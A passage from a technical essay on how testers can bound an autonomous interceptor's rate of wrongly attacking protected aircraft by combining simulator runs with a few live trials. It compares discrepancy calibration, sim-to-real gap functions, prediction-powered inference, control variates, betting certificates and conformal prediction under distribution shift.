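They acknowledge that their framework also doesn't cover cases where the experiments measure a different quantity from the one of interest, or where most of the data come from a distantly related system. Weapon testers often have this problem. If they fly the interceptor only against target drones, they learn little about the margin it would compute for an air ambulance.

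### The interceptor with a discrepancy

With few real observations, experts may have to judge the size of the discrepancy themselves, according to mogp-emulator's *Discussion*, part of the online documentation for a software package. Suppose the engineers who built the interceptor's simulator judge that its margin could be wrong by up to 0.5 in either direction. The real mean margin could then be anywhere from 2.5 to 4.5, and the failure interval is

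$$\Phi(-4.5)\approx 3.4\times10^{-6}\quad\text{to}\quad\Phi(-2.5)\approx 6.2\times10^{-3}.$$

| What is uncertain | Mean margin | Failure interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter *m* only | 3 to 4 | 3.2 in 100,000 to 1.35 in 1,000 | 43 |
| Discrepancy of up to 0.5 only, with *m* known to be 3.5 | 3 to 4 | 3.2 in 100,000 to 1.35 in 1,000 | 43 |
| Both | 2.5 to 4.5 | 3.4 in a million to 6.2 in 1,000 | about 1,800 |
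| Both, plus a surrogate error of up to 0.2 | 2.3 to 4.7 | 1.3 in a million to 1.1 in 100 | about 8,200 |

The upper end is now more than 12 times the limit. Even if the testers established that *m* is exactly 3.5, a discrepancy of 0.5 would leave them with the interval they started with, and the weapon might still exceed the limit. To show that it meets the limit at *m* = 3.5, they would need to show that the simulator overstates the margin by no more than 0.21.

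The table adds the errors as intervals, so it covers the case where they are all in the same direction. Roy and Oberkampf combine errors this way. An analyst who treated the errors as independent random variables would get a narrower range, but would need a reason to think they tend to cancel.

### When an error changes the next image

The calculation so far adds the discrepancy once, to a single margin. But an autonomous weapon steers after processing each image, and its steering determines where it takes the next one. An error in one simulated image can therefore change every image after it.

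Let *e<sub>k</sub>* be the difference between the real and simulated viewing angles after *k* images, starting from zero. Suppose each simulated image adds an error *b*, and steering multiplies the existing difference by *a*. Then

$$e_{k+1}=a\,e_k+b,\qquad e_n=b\,\frac{a^n-1}{a-1}.$$

If each image adds 0.02 degrees and steering shrinks the existing difference by 5% each time (*a* = 0.95), the difference after 50 images is 0.37 degrees. If steering enlarges it by 5% (*a* = 1.05), the difference is 4.2 degrees, and the software receives images of the aircraft from a noticeably different angle. Testers who compared real and simulated images one at a time would find the same 0.02-degree error in both cases. Replaying recorded images through the software wouldn't reveal the problem either, because a recording doesn't change when the software steers differently.

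A small error can also change a decision. If the simulated margin is 0.1 and the real one is −0.1, the simulated interceptor holds off and the real one attacks. The same can happen earlier in the flight, when the software chooses whether to fly closer for a better view. Once the choices differ, the real and simulated flights are different encounters, so comparing their later images is a poor test of how accurately the simulator draws them.

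Control engineers have begun to bound this kind of error one step at a time. A simulation-gap function gives, for each state of a machine and each command, a limit on how far two models can disagree about what happens next. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, define it by

$$\left|\hat f_i(x,u)-f_i(x,u)\right|\le\gamma_i(x,u).$$

Here *x* is the current state, *u* is the command, and *f<sub>i</sub>* is a simple mathematical model's prediction of one part of the next state, such as a robot's position. *f̂<sub>i</sub>* is a detailed simulator's prediction of the same part. Sangeerth and Jagtap run both for a single time step from a grid of states and commands, and train a neural network to output a value above every gap they observe between the two predictions. They then add an allowance for states and commands between the grid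 points, and design a controller that works for any simulator behavior within those limits.

The allowance depends on Lipschitz constants, which cap how much a function's output can change per unit change in its input. Sangeerth and Jagtap fix the constant for their neural network during training, but they must estimate the constants for the gap itself from data. The guarantee fails if those estimates are too low. The allowance can also be large. For a small wheeled robot in a 3-by-3 area, it is about 0.2, nearly twice the largest gap of 0.11 that the network allowed at the grid points.

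In the robot experiment, a controller designed for the simple model drove the simulated robot into an obstacle, while one designed to tolerate the gap reached the target. In a similar pendulum experiment, the controller that ignored the gap let the pendulum swing outside its permitted range, and the one designed to tolerate it kept the pendulum inside.

The 2025 method assumes that the detailed simulator gives the same result every time. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) drop that assumption in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*. In a simulator with random variation, a controller for a wheeled TurtleBot robot based on an earlier deterministic gap function collided in 44 of 1,000 runs. They then repeated each step 1,000 times from every grid point and bounded the gap between the simple model and the simulator's average next state. This bound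 requires smoothness constants and a limit on the simulator's variance, all of which they estimate from data. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

This is an improvement, but it still falls short of a failure bound for a weapon. The formal guarantee of about 96% is for the average path, not for each run. The proof also bounds the chance of error at one state and command at a time without adding up those chances over the whole grid, so the figure is better read as applying to each point. The 1,000 runs all began from the same position, and having no collisions in 1,000 runs is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate of up to 3 in 1,000, which is six times the interceptor's limit.

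Both papers compare a simple model with a detailed simulator that stands in for reality. Neither measures the gap between simulation and a physical robot, and both leave that for future work.

The smoothness assumption is also a poor fit for target recognition. The robot's position changes gradually with its commands, but a decision to attack is a jump, which no finite smoothness constant covers. Testers could instead bound the error in the margin, as in the table above, and count an encounter as undecided if its margin is within that error of zero. They would still need a grid, and collecting the data took 8.7 hours for the TurtleBot, which has three state variables, whereas an infrared image has hundreds of thousands of pixels. A gap function might therefore be practical for the interceptor's flight but not for its camera.

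### Predicting conditions nobody has tested

Both ways of handling discrepancy have problems outside the tested conditions. Far from the data, the mean of a Gaussian process centred on zero returns to zero, so the Kennedy-O'Hagan prediction becomes that of the fitted simulator alone. The uncertainty about the discrepancy levels off at the spread the analyst set at the start. O'Hagan warns that the resulting prediction intervals are wide but may still be too narrow. Roy and Oberkampf's interval keeps growing with distance from the data, but it is based on the assumption that the disagreement between simulation and experiment follows the fitted trend.

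The simple machine lets us compare the two methods directly. Suppose the Roy-Oberkampf analysts know from a bench test that the efficiency is 0.65. They compare the simulator with the machine, without measurement noise, at efforts of 1, 2, 3 and 4, find disagreements of 0.03, 0.12, 0.25 and 0.43, and extend a straight line through them. The Kennedy-O'Hagan analysts use their fitted efficiency of 0.535 and a discrepancy that has returned to zero.

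| Effort | Real work | Kennedy-O'Hagan central prediction | Roy-Oberkampf range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.21 | 2.95 to 4.85 |
| 8 | 3.71 | 4.28 | 3.87 to 6.53 |

The Roy-Oberkampf range barely contains the truth at an effort of 6 and misses it at 8, because the friction loss curves away from the straight line. The Kennedy-O'Hagan prediction is closer in both cases, partly because the wrong efficiency already includes some of the friction, but its error also grows, from 0.21 at 6 to 0.57 at 8. If the analysts knew how friction behaves, they could improve the first method by fitting a curve instead of a line, or the second by giving the Gaussian process a better prior.

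*A Frequentist Approach to Computer Model Calibration* (2014), citing Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan, states that successful extrapolation in Bayesian calibration requires parameters and a discrepancy with clear meanings, and accurate prior information about both.

Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, are more optimistic. They extend the 2022 method with a term for more complicated discrepancies. On one test problem with a true parameter of 2.5, their estimates were typically off by about 0.01, compared with 0.5 for Kennedy and O'Hagan's method. Their predictions outside the tested range were also closer to the truth than those of a standard least-squares method. However, the analysis assumed that the discrepancy averaged zero over the tested range, which was exactly true in that problem. Their stronger evidence comes from mirrors for chip-making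 machines, where the method accurately predicted behaviour at temperatures far above those in its data. It is unclear whether the method would work as well for a camera's view of an unfamiliar landscape, since testers have much less idea of what the average discrepancy should be.

For conditions the interceptor's testers have sampled well, the Kennedy-O'Hagan method is better because it corrects a consistent error instead of widening the interval in both directions. For untested conditions, a stated bound on the discrepancy is easier to examine than a Gaussian process, since an official can ask who chose it and why. If the testers have flown only over desert and the interceptor will defend an airfield in snow, the bound of 0.5 is a judgement about the simulator's error in snow. If the bound should have been 1, the upper end of the failure interval is 23 in 1,000 instead of 6.2 in 1,000. A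 few live trials in snow, each paired with a simulated run of the same encounter, would give the testers some evidence for choosing between the two bounds.

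## How far can a handful of live trials narrow the range?

Suppose the testers fly the interceptor past a protected aircraft 20 times, choosing the conditions at random from those it will meet in service, and it holds off every time. If the failure probability is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A weapon that attacks one protected aircraft in ten would still complete 20 clean trials about 12% of the time. The largest *p* that leaves at least a 5% chance of *n* clean trials is

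$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n},$$

which is 13.9% for 20 trials. This is a 95% upper bound, because testers who follow the rule will understate the true failure probability in at most 5% of test campaigns.

| Clean live trials | 95% upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 5,990 | 0.05% (the interceptor's limit) |

The testers would therefore need 5,990 clean trials to show that the interceptor meets its limit of 5 wrong attacks in 10,000 encounters. An interceptor with a mean margin of 3.5 has a failure probability of 2.3 in 10,000, less than half the limit, but only a 25% chance of completing 5,990 trials without a wrong attack.

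### Why simulator runs cannot lower the bound

Suppose an analyst adds a million reassuring simulated encounters to the 20 clean trials, reports an upper bound of 9% on the failure probability, and claims that the method is valid however bad the simulator is. The method must then be valid even for a simulator that has nothing to do with the weapon and produces the same million runs whatever the real failure probability. If the weapon fails in 10% of encounters, it will still complete 20 clean trials 12% of the time, and each time the analyst will report a bound that is too low. That error rate is higher than the 5% the method allows.

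The same argument rules out any bound below 13.9%. Running the live trials in harder conditions doesn't lower this floor either, because the weapon might fail equally often in all conditions. The chance of 20 trials without a failure would then be the same wherever the testers ran them.

To get below the floor, testers have to assume something, such as a limit on how far the simulator can be from reality or a shape for the distribution of the margin. The tighter bound may well be correct, but 20 clean trials can't confirm the assumption behind it.

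### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

Live trials can still correct a simulator's average error. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a method called SureSim. It is based on prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that combines a few reliable measurements with many cheap predictions. Astronomers can use it, for example, when people have classified a few galaxies by eye and software has classified the rest. SureSim has five steps:

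1. Choose a large number of real test conditions at random and build a simulated copy of each.
2. Run the simulator on every copy and record a score *f* between 0 and 1.
3. Pick *n* of the conditions at random, run a live trial in each and record its score *Y*.
4. Average the differences *Y* − *f* over the *n* pairs. This is the correction term, or "rectifier".
5. Add the correction to the simulator's average score over all the conditions.

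If there are *N* conditions without a live trial, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)+\frac1{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N}f_i .$$

For example, if the simulated robot averages 0.90 and the real one averages 0.05 less than its simulated copy in the paired trials, the estimate is 0.85. The simulator's average error cancels out, apart from sampling error, because the live trials are a random sample of the conditions.

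To get a confidence interval, SureSim computes one number for each condition. The number is *f* if the condition had no live trial, and *f* plus (*Y* − *f*) multiplied by (*n* + *N*)/*n* if it had one. The multiplier makes the few measured differences represent all the conditions. The average of these numbers is the estimate above. SureSim then uses a procedure by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas that tests each candidate value for the true mean and keeps those it can't reject. The procedure requires only the lowest and highest values the numbers could take, so the interval is valid even for small samples.

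A two-stage version computes separate intervals for the correction and for the simulated average, then adds them. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses it to evaluate robots on fine manipulation. The two-stage version is less efficient because each interval has to be wider for the sum to reach the required confidence.

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm that picked up objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and put them on a plate or in a box. The robot got partial credit, such as half a point for a successful grasp. They ran two control programs, a diffusion policy trained on a single object and a more general model called π0, and calculated 90% intervals from 60 paired evaluations.

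| Control program | Correlation of live and simulated scores | Average live score | Variance of live scores | Variance of the differences | Live trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.246 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.825 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, without the hardest position | −0.05 | 0.983 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

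For the diffusion policy, 700 extra simulations reduced the interval's width from 0.187 to 0.16. Further simulations would have helped little, because the correction term still came from only 60 pairs. In the π0 test with four positions, the gain levelled off after about 500 extra simulations.

Simulation helps only if the differences between live and simulated scores vary less than the live scores. When π0 started from the three easier positions, it nearly always succeeded, so its live scores hardly varied. The simulator did not predict the few failures, and subtracting its scores added noise. None of the SureSim variants beat live trials alone in this case.

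That case is the closest of the three to a weapon that rarely fails. Suppose the interceptor's testers score a wrong attack as 1 and holding off as 0, and see no wrong attacks, live or simulated, in 30 pairs. The correction is zero, so the estimate is the simulator's failure rate, perhaps 2.3 in 10,000. But the 30 pairs can't rule out that the real weapon attacks in 9% of the encounters where the simulated one holds off. The upper end of any valid 95% interval is at least 9.5%.

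The guarantee also requires the extra simulated conditions to come from the same population as the live ones. Badithela and colleagues had about 120 real objects and took the extra simulated ones from a library of 3D models. In the π0 test with four positions, the average simulated score was 0.820 on copies of the real objects and 0.772 on the library objects. Some of that gap may be due to chance. If the library objects really are harder, the estimate will be too low, and the correction term won't fix this error because it is calculated only from the real objects and their copies.

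### Control variates in driving tests

The control variate method, which combines a cheap simulator with an expensive one, also works with live trials in place of the expensive simulator. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use it to estimate the average performance of self-driving cars and a robot dog. With *n* paired trials, *k* extra simulations and a correlation of ρ between live and simulated results, the variance of the estimate is

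$$\frac1n\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)\mathrm{Var}(Y).$$

The number of live trials that simulation can replace depends almost entirely on ρ, the correlation between simulated and real results. For cars at intersections, the simulator reconstructed real drives, and the correlation for the distance to the nearest vehicle was 0.995. With 781 extra simulations, 138 paired drives were as informative as 807 real drives alone. For the robot dog's speed errors, the correlation was 0.07, and the method reduced the variance by only 0.3%.

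Luo and colleagues then fitted a function that predicts the robot dog's real error from its simulated error and the commanded velocity. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but fitting the function used 40 or 50 of the 200 live trials, so the variance fell by only about 6%. They say this is equivalent to running 38% more live trials. But the variance is inversely proportional to the number of trials, so about 13 more trials (6%) would have had the same effect.

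This method can be badly wrong when failures are rare, because it estimates the variance from the live trials. If 30 paired trials contain no wrong attacks, the estimated variance is zero, and the formula gives a failure interval from 0 to 0. Badithela and colleagues warn that control-variate intervals have no guarantee for small samples. In their tests, which used one simulator in place of the real world, adding simulations could make these intervals miss the true mean more often. Luo and colleagues say that their method covers average performance and that measuring rare, severe outcomes is a separate task.

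### Letting simulators place the bets

Pairing is impractical if testers can't reproduce a live trial closely in simulation. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) avoids pairing by using simulators only to place imaginary bets on live results. Chen and Weng had outlined the idea in a short note, *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026).

To test a candidate value μ for the true mean, the algorithm starts with a wealth of 1. Before each live trial it chooses a stake λ, which is positive if it expects a result above μ and negative if it expects one below. When the result *y* arrives, it multiplies the wealth by

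$$1+\lambda\,(y-\mu).$$

If a candidate μ is the true mean, the bets are fair, so the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The algorithm therefore rejects any candidate whose wealth reaches 20. The certificate is the interval from the lowest to the highest remaining candidate.

Better bets reject false candidates sooner, which narrows the interval. Each simulator in a bank of simulators supplies a predicted mean and variance for the live results. The algorithm averages these predictions, giving more weight to simulators that have predicted the live results well so far. From the weighted mean *m* and variance *v* it computes the stake

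$$\lambda=\kappa\,\frac{m-\mu}{v+(m-\mu)^2},$$

where κ, between 0 and 1, controls how boldly it bets. A cap on the stake keeps the wealth above zero.

Only live results change the wealth, and the algorithm sets each stake before it has the result. The 95% guarantee therefore holds even with a bad simulator, though the interval can be wider. Testers can also check the interval after every trial and stop whenever they like, which would invalidate the guarantees of many standard methods.

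Chen and Weng report that their certificates were 51.6% narrower on average than those from nine other methods. They were 32.26% narrower with 30 or fewer samples and 10% narrower with 10 or fewer. These averages exclude SureSim, which Chen and Weng could apply in only one experiment. A deliberately biased bank of simulators still narrowed the intervals by 22.9% on average, but the spread was 60 percentage points, so it probably widened some of them.

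None of their robot tests measured a rare failure. They measured how accurately a humanoid robot followed joystick commands and how far a robot dog moved when a swinging steel ball hit it. They also reanalysed 48 runs of a wheeled robot arm to see how often, how quickly and how precisely it found its targets. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, their earlier paper with a third author (Chen, Mahboob and Weng), treats failure probability as a special case of an average and acknowledges that live testing is inefficient when outcomes are rare. But it produces a single estimate without an interval, and its test on a physical robot measured how accurately an arm placed a bucket.

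For the interceptor, we can work out the best that betting could do. Score a wrong attack as 1 and holding off as 0. The boldest possible bet against a wrong attack is λ = −1/(1 − μ), since anything larger would leave the wealth negative after a single wrong attack. Each clean trial then multiplies the wealth by 1/(1 − μ), and after *n* clean trials the wealth is

$$\frac{1}{(1-\mu)^n}\ge 20\quad\text{when}\quad \mu\ge 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

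Even with perfect simulators, 20 trials without a failure cannot bring the upper bound below 13.9%, and the testers can get the same figure from the formula without simulators.

The 51.6% is compatible with this because many of the other methods give bounds far above the floor. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for bounded measurements and one of the methods compared, gives an upper bound of 30% after 20 clean trials. A better method could halve that to 15% and still be above 13.9%.

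### Measuring the margin instead of pass or fail

A pass-or-fail record treats a margin of 0.1 and a margin of 6 as the same result. If the interceptor's software logs its recognition margin, the testers can use the actual values. Suppose 100 live margins average 3.5 and the testers know that the standard deviation is 1. The average has a standard error of 0.1, so the 95% interval for the mean margin is 3.30 to 3.70. The failure interval is then

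$$\Phi(-3.70)\approx 1.1\times10^{-4}\quad\text{to}\quad\Phi(-3.30)\approx4.8\times10^{-4}.$$

The interceptor's failure probability is between 1.1 and 4.8 in 10,000, which meets its limit of 5 in 10,000. If the same 100 trials were scored only as pass or fail, a record with no failures would allow a failure probability of up to 295 in 10,000.

Much of this gain depends on knowing the standard deviation. If the testers have to estimate it from the same 100 trials, an error in the estimate greatly affects the far tail. The failure interval widens to about 0.3 to 15 in 10,000, about as wide as it was before any live trials.

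| What the testers record and assume | Failure interval after 100 trials, per 10,000 | Trials needed to bring the upper end down to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, with no failures | 0 to 295 | 5,990 |
| Margins, normal curve, standard deviation estimated as 1 | 0.3 to 15 | about 630 |
| Margins, normal curve, standard deviation known to be 1 | 1.1 to 4.8 | 88 |

(The two rows for margins assume that the average is 3.5 however many trials the testers fly.)

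Simulation helps more with margins than with pass-or-fail results because margins differ from trial to trial, so the simulator has variation to predict. Suppose simulated and live margins have a correlation of 0.9 and testers can run many more simulations than live trials. By the control variate formula, about 17 live trials, each paired with a simulation, would estimate the mean margin as precisely as 88 live trials alone. The testers would have to measure the correlation because it varies widely, and was 0.995 for one driving measure but 0.07 for the robot dog. Camera noise also limits the correlation, because a simulator can copy a live trial's angle and distance but not its noise.

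The drawback of measuring margins is that the result depends on the normal curve in a region where the testers have no data. If margins have a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of 100 is typically about 1. An attack requires a margin below 0, so the calculation extends the curve past the lowest recorded margin. Without an assumption about the curve's shape, the floor applies to margins as well, because a weapon with a 3% failure probability would produce 100 good margins about 5% of the time.

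Sun glare could make the assumption fail badly. Suppose glare lowers the margin by 5 in one encounter in 1,000. The true failure probability is then about 12 in 10,000, more than twice the limit, but 100 random trials have a 90% chance of including no glare. If they include none, the testers would have 100 margins that fit a normal curve well and an interval that ends at 4.8.

The logged margin may also miss some kinds of failure. A real weapon might compute a good margin for an air ambulance and then hit it because the tracking software confused it with a nearby drone. For failures like this, the testers would have only a pass-or-fail record, with its floor, unless they found another quantity to measure.

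### Choosing which trials to fly

Random trials are a poor way to find a rare danger. Thirty of them would probably miss glare that affects one encounter in 100. If the testers instead list ten kinds of conditions, including glare, and fly three trials in each, they are certain to test the weapon in glare, but this works only for dangers they have thought to list.

*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for choosing tests that cover the range of conditions and are likely to reveal failures. The method shortlists scenarios unlike those already tested and predicts the real result of each, using the simulator and a model fitted to the real results so far. It then picks a varied batch of predicted failures to test and updates the model with the results.

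The method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods, in tasks that included driving, a robot arm and a robot dog. In two of the four tasks, a second simulator stood in for the real system. Parashar and colleagues want to find many different failures and don't try to estimate how often failures happen. The share of failures among their tests would usually far overestimate the failure probability, because the method selects tests to find failures.

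Targeted trials are much better at showing a weapon is unsafe than at showing it is safe. Suppose weather records show that glare affects one encounter in 100, and the testers decide in advance to fly two trials in glare. If both end in a wrong attack, the failure probability in glare is at least 22% with 95% confidence. Glare alone then causes at least 22 wrong attacks in 10,000 encounters, more than four times the limit, so two trials are enough to reject the weapon. If the interceptor holds off both times, the testers have learned very little, because a weapon that wrongly attacks in half of all glare encounters would also hold off twice a quarter of the time.

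When the testers already know where their ignorance lies, they should fly where it adds most to the upper end of the failure interval. Suppose half the encounters will be over desert and half over snow, with a best estimate of 3.5 for the mean margin in both. After earlier trials over desert, that figure could be wrong by 0.1. Over snow, where nobody has flown, it could be wrong by 1. The upper end of the failure interval is the average over the two landscapes:

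$$\tfrac12\,\Phi(-3.4)+\tfrac12\,\Phi(-2.5)\approx 33\ \text{in}\ 10{,}000.$$

Even enough desert trials to establish the margin there exactly could reduce this only to 32 in 10,000. If the testers fly 25 trials over snow and the margins average 3.5, the uncertainty there shrinks to about 0.4 and the upper end falls to 6.4 in 10,000. That is still slightly above the limit and depends on the normal curve. For future work, Badithela and colleagues similarly propose running more real trials where simulation and reality differ most.

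Testers who want to both estimate the failure rate and search for failures need to keep the two sets of trials separate, because SureSim and the floor formula both require conditions chosen at random. If the testers fly 20 random trials and 10 targeted ones, all without failure, the upper bound is still the 13.9% given by the 20 random trials. They could use the 9.5% bound for 30 trials only if they could show that the interceptor is at least as likely to fail in the targeted conditions as in an average encounter.

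## Do distribution-free guarantees survive the move from simulation to reality?

Logged margins narrow the failure interval only if they follow a normal curve into a tail where the testers have no data. Distribution-free methods give guarantees that hold whatever the shape of the curve. Roboticists increasingly use one called conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s. Its quickest version, split conformal prediction, would work like this for the interceptor:

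1. Use one set of encounters to fit a rule that forecasts the recognition margin from conditions such as distance and haze.
2. Take *n* further encounters, the calibration set, and give each a score *R*, the forecast margin minus the observed one.
3. Choose a permitted error rate δ, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one with rank *p* as the threshold.
4. Predict that the next encounter's score will be no higher than the threshold.

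The rank is

$$p=\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration encounters and a permitted error rate of 5%, *p* is 95. If the 95th-lowest score is 1.6, the testers predict that the next margin will be at most 1.6 below its forecast.

This prediction is right at least 95% of the time if the *n* + 1 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank, so the chance that it is among the *p* lowest is *p*/(*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − δ. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) adds that without ties the chance is at most 1 − δ + 1/(*n* + 1), so the threshold is hardly higher than necessary.

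The 95% guarantee is an average over all encounters. If haze affects one encounter in ten, a threshold that is always right in clear air but right only half the time in haze is still right 95% of the time overall. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) points out that the method guarantees nothing for any particular set of conditions.

### Why a rare failure needs thousands of cases

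To bound wrong attacks, the testers can skip the forecast and use the margin with its sign reversed as the score. The strictest threshold is then the lowest margin in the calibration set, and the next margin falls below it with probability 1/(*n* + 1). No error rate smaller than that is available. If the testers ask for one, *p* exceeds *n* and the threshold is infinite, as Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, note. The interceptor's limit of 5 wrong attacks in 10,000 encounters requires

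$$\frac{1}{n+1}\le 0.0005,\quad\text{so}\quad n\ge 1{,}999.$$

Twenty live trials could certify an error rate of 1 in 21, or 4.8%.

The conformal guarantee needs 1,999 calibration cases, a third of the 5,990 clean live trials needed for a 95% upper bound, because it is weaker. It holds on average over all the calibration sets the testers might have drawn. About 37% of sets that size would give a threshold that the interceptor crosses more than 5 times in 10,000, and 5% would give one that it crosses more than 15 times in 10,000. The testers will have only one set and won't know whether it is one of these.

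### Calibrating on simulated encounters

Nobody will fly 1,999 live trials against protected aircraft. A simulator can run that many encounters in an afternoon, but a real encounter is not exchangeable with simulated ones. Suppose the simulated and real margins are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but the simulated margins average 3.5 and the real ones 3.2. After a very large number of simulated runs, the testers would estimate that the margin falls below 0.21 in 5 of every 10,000 encounters, when the real rate is about 14 in 10,000. More simulated runs would make the testers more confident in their estimate without bringing it closer to the real rate.

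Cauchois and colleagues measured this loss of coverage on nine standard data sets. They built 95% prediction intervals in the usual way, then changed how often different inputs appeared in the test data. Even small changes often pushed the coverage below 95%, sometimes far below. They also cite Recht and colleagues, who followed the original procedures to collect new test images for two image-recognition benchmarks. The error rates of published models rose by 50 to 100% on the new images. Simulated infrared images probably differ from real ones more than those new test images differed from the originals.

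### Reweighting the simulated cases

Weighted conformal prediction restores the guarantee if the testers know how much more often each set of conditions *x* occurs in reality than in simulation. This is the likelihood ratio

$$w(x)=\frac{f_{\text{real}}(x)}{f_{\text{sim}}(x)} .$$

Each calibration score then counts in proportion to its ratio instead of equally:

$$p_i=\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}w(x_j)+w(x)} .$$

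The threshold is the lowest score at which the cumulative weight reaches 1 − δ. The new encounter's score is treated as infinite and has weight *w*(*x*) divided by the same denominator.

If haze affects 10% of simulated encounters and 40% of real ones, each hazy run gets a weight of 4 and each clear run a weight of 2/3. By a common rule of thumb, 10,000 runs weighted this way give about as much precision as 5,000 unweighted ones. The testers would need about 8,000 simulated runs, instead of 1,999, to certify the limit for an encounter in haze.

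Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by NASA airfoils, using 5,000 random splits of the data and a coverage target of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of test cases when they were drawn in the same way as the calibration data, but only 82.2% when some inputs were made more common in the test set. Weighting the calibration data by the true ratio of test to calibration input densities raised coverage to 90.8%, though coverage varied more from split to split.

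They knew the true ratio because they had created the shift. Weapon testers could use weather records to estimate the ratio for haze. Cauchois and colleagues object that the ratio is hard to estimate when there are many inputs, as in a camera image.

The method also requires that the same conditions produce the same distribution of margins in simulation and in reality. Like importance sampling, it can correct for haze occurring too often or too rarely in the simulation, but not for haze that looks unrealistic in the simulated images.

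### Allowing for a stated distance

Robust conformal prediction, a method from Cauchois and colleagues, assumes only that the real distribution of scores is within some distance of the calibration distribution. The testers choose that distance and set the threshold high enough for the worst distribution within it.

One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If it is at most ε, the rank becomes

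$$p=\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta+\varepsilon)\rceil ,$$

so the testers aim for an error rate of δ − ε in simulation and keep ε in reserve. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) shows that no finite threshold exists once ε reaches δ.

Its running example is an F-16 that must stay at least 60 feet up. The data came from one simulated flight with random noise added to the altitude, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for testing. The estimated distance between the two sets of scores was 0.142. With 2,000 calibration flights, only the robust threshold reached the 80% target. By the formula above, it was set for an error rate of 5.8% in simulation to guarantee at most 20% after the shift.

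In a second experiment, a simulated robot arm picked up a box, and the test runs shifted the range of starting positions by one centimetre in each of two directions. The estimated distance was 0.051. For the interceptor, ε must be below 0.0005, so a distance of 0.051 would be about a hundred times too large.

Both estimates of ε also used at least 800 runs of the shifted system, which in weapon testing would mean live trials. Zhao and colleagues, who extend the method to drone swarms, say that ε is often unknown beforehand and treat it as a setting the user chooses.

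*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) criticises the robust method because it guards against the worst joint change in conditions and outcomes without separating the two. The interceptor's testers could use weather records to weight for haze and keep ε for errors in the simulated images. This would make the threshold less extreme, but they would still have to choose ε.

### Adding the distance to the failure probability

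Total variation also gives a direct bound on the failure probability, without any calibration set. The distance is the largest difference in probability over all events, and a wrong attack is one of those events, so

$$p_{\text{real}}\le p_{\text{sim}}+\varepsilon .$$

At *m* = 4, the simulated failure probability is 3.2 in 100,000. If the distance is 0.01, the bound is about 1%, which is roughly 300 times the simulated rate and 20 times the limit.

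The bound can't be tightened without more information. The real world could match the simulator in 99% of encounters and produce a wrong attack in the other 1%. Its distance from the simulator would then be at most 0.01, and its failure probability would be about 1%.

A distance of 0.01 is very small. Two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 are that far apart when their means differ by 0.025. If the real mean margin were 3.975 instead of 4, the failure probability would be 3.5 in 100,000, but the bound would still be 1%. For the bound to meet the limit, the simulated mean would have to be within about 0.001 of the real one.

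Other descriptions of the gap give very different bounds. A bounded likelihood ratio multiplies the simulated rate instead of adding to it. If no outcome is more than *L* times as likely in reality as in simulation, then

$$p_{\text{real}}=\int_{\text{failures}} \frac{f_{\text{real}}(x)}{f_{\text{sim}}(x)}\,f_{\text{sim}}(x)\,dx\le L\,p_{\text{sim}} .$$

With *L* = 10, the bound at *m* = 4 is 3.2 in 10,000, which meets the limit. Any *L* up to about 15 would also meet it.

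The drawback is that the simulator has to produce every kind of real failure at least occasionally. If it shows sun glare in one encounter in 10,000 and the real rate is one in 1,000, a ratio of 10 covers the error. If it leaves glare out, the ratio is infinite and there is no bound. Total variation stays finite in that case, but leaving out something that affects one encounter in 1,000 can add up to 0.001 to the distance, which is twice the limit.

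Chi-squared divergence, which Cauchois and colleagues' method also allows, averages the squared relative difference between the two distributions. If that average is at most ρ, the bound is

$$p_{\text{real}}\le p_{\text{sim}}+\sqrt{\rho\,p_{\text{sim}}(1-p_{\text{sim}})} .$$

*When Environments Shift* (2026) discusses another option, the Lévy–Prokhorov distance. A bound on this distance allows every score to move by up to a stated amount, and a stated share of scores to move by any amount.

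The table applies each description to the same error. The simulated margins average 4, the real ones average 3.9, and the true failure probability is 4.8 in 100,000.

| How the testers describe the gap | Size of the gap | Upper bound on the real failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.04 | 4 in 100 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.01 | 6 in 10,000 |
| Every margin wrong by at most a stated amount | 0.1 | 4.8 in 100,000 |
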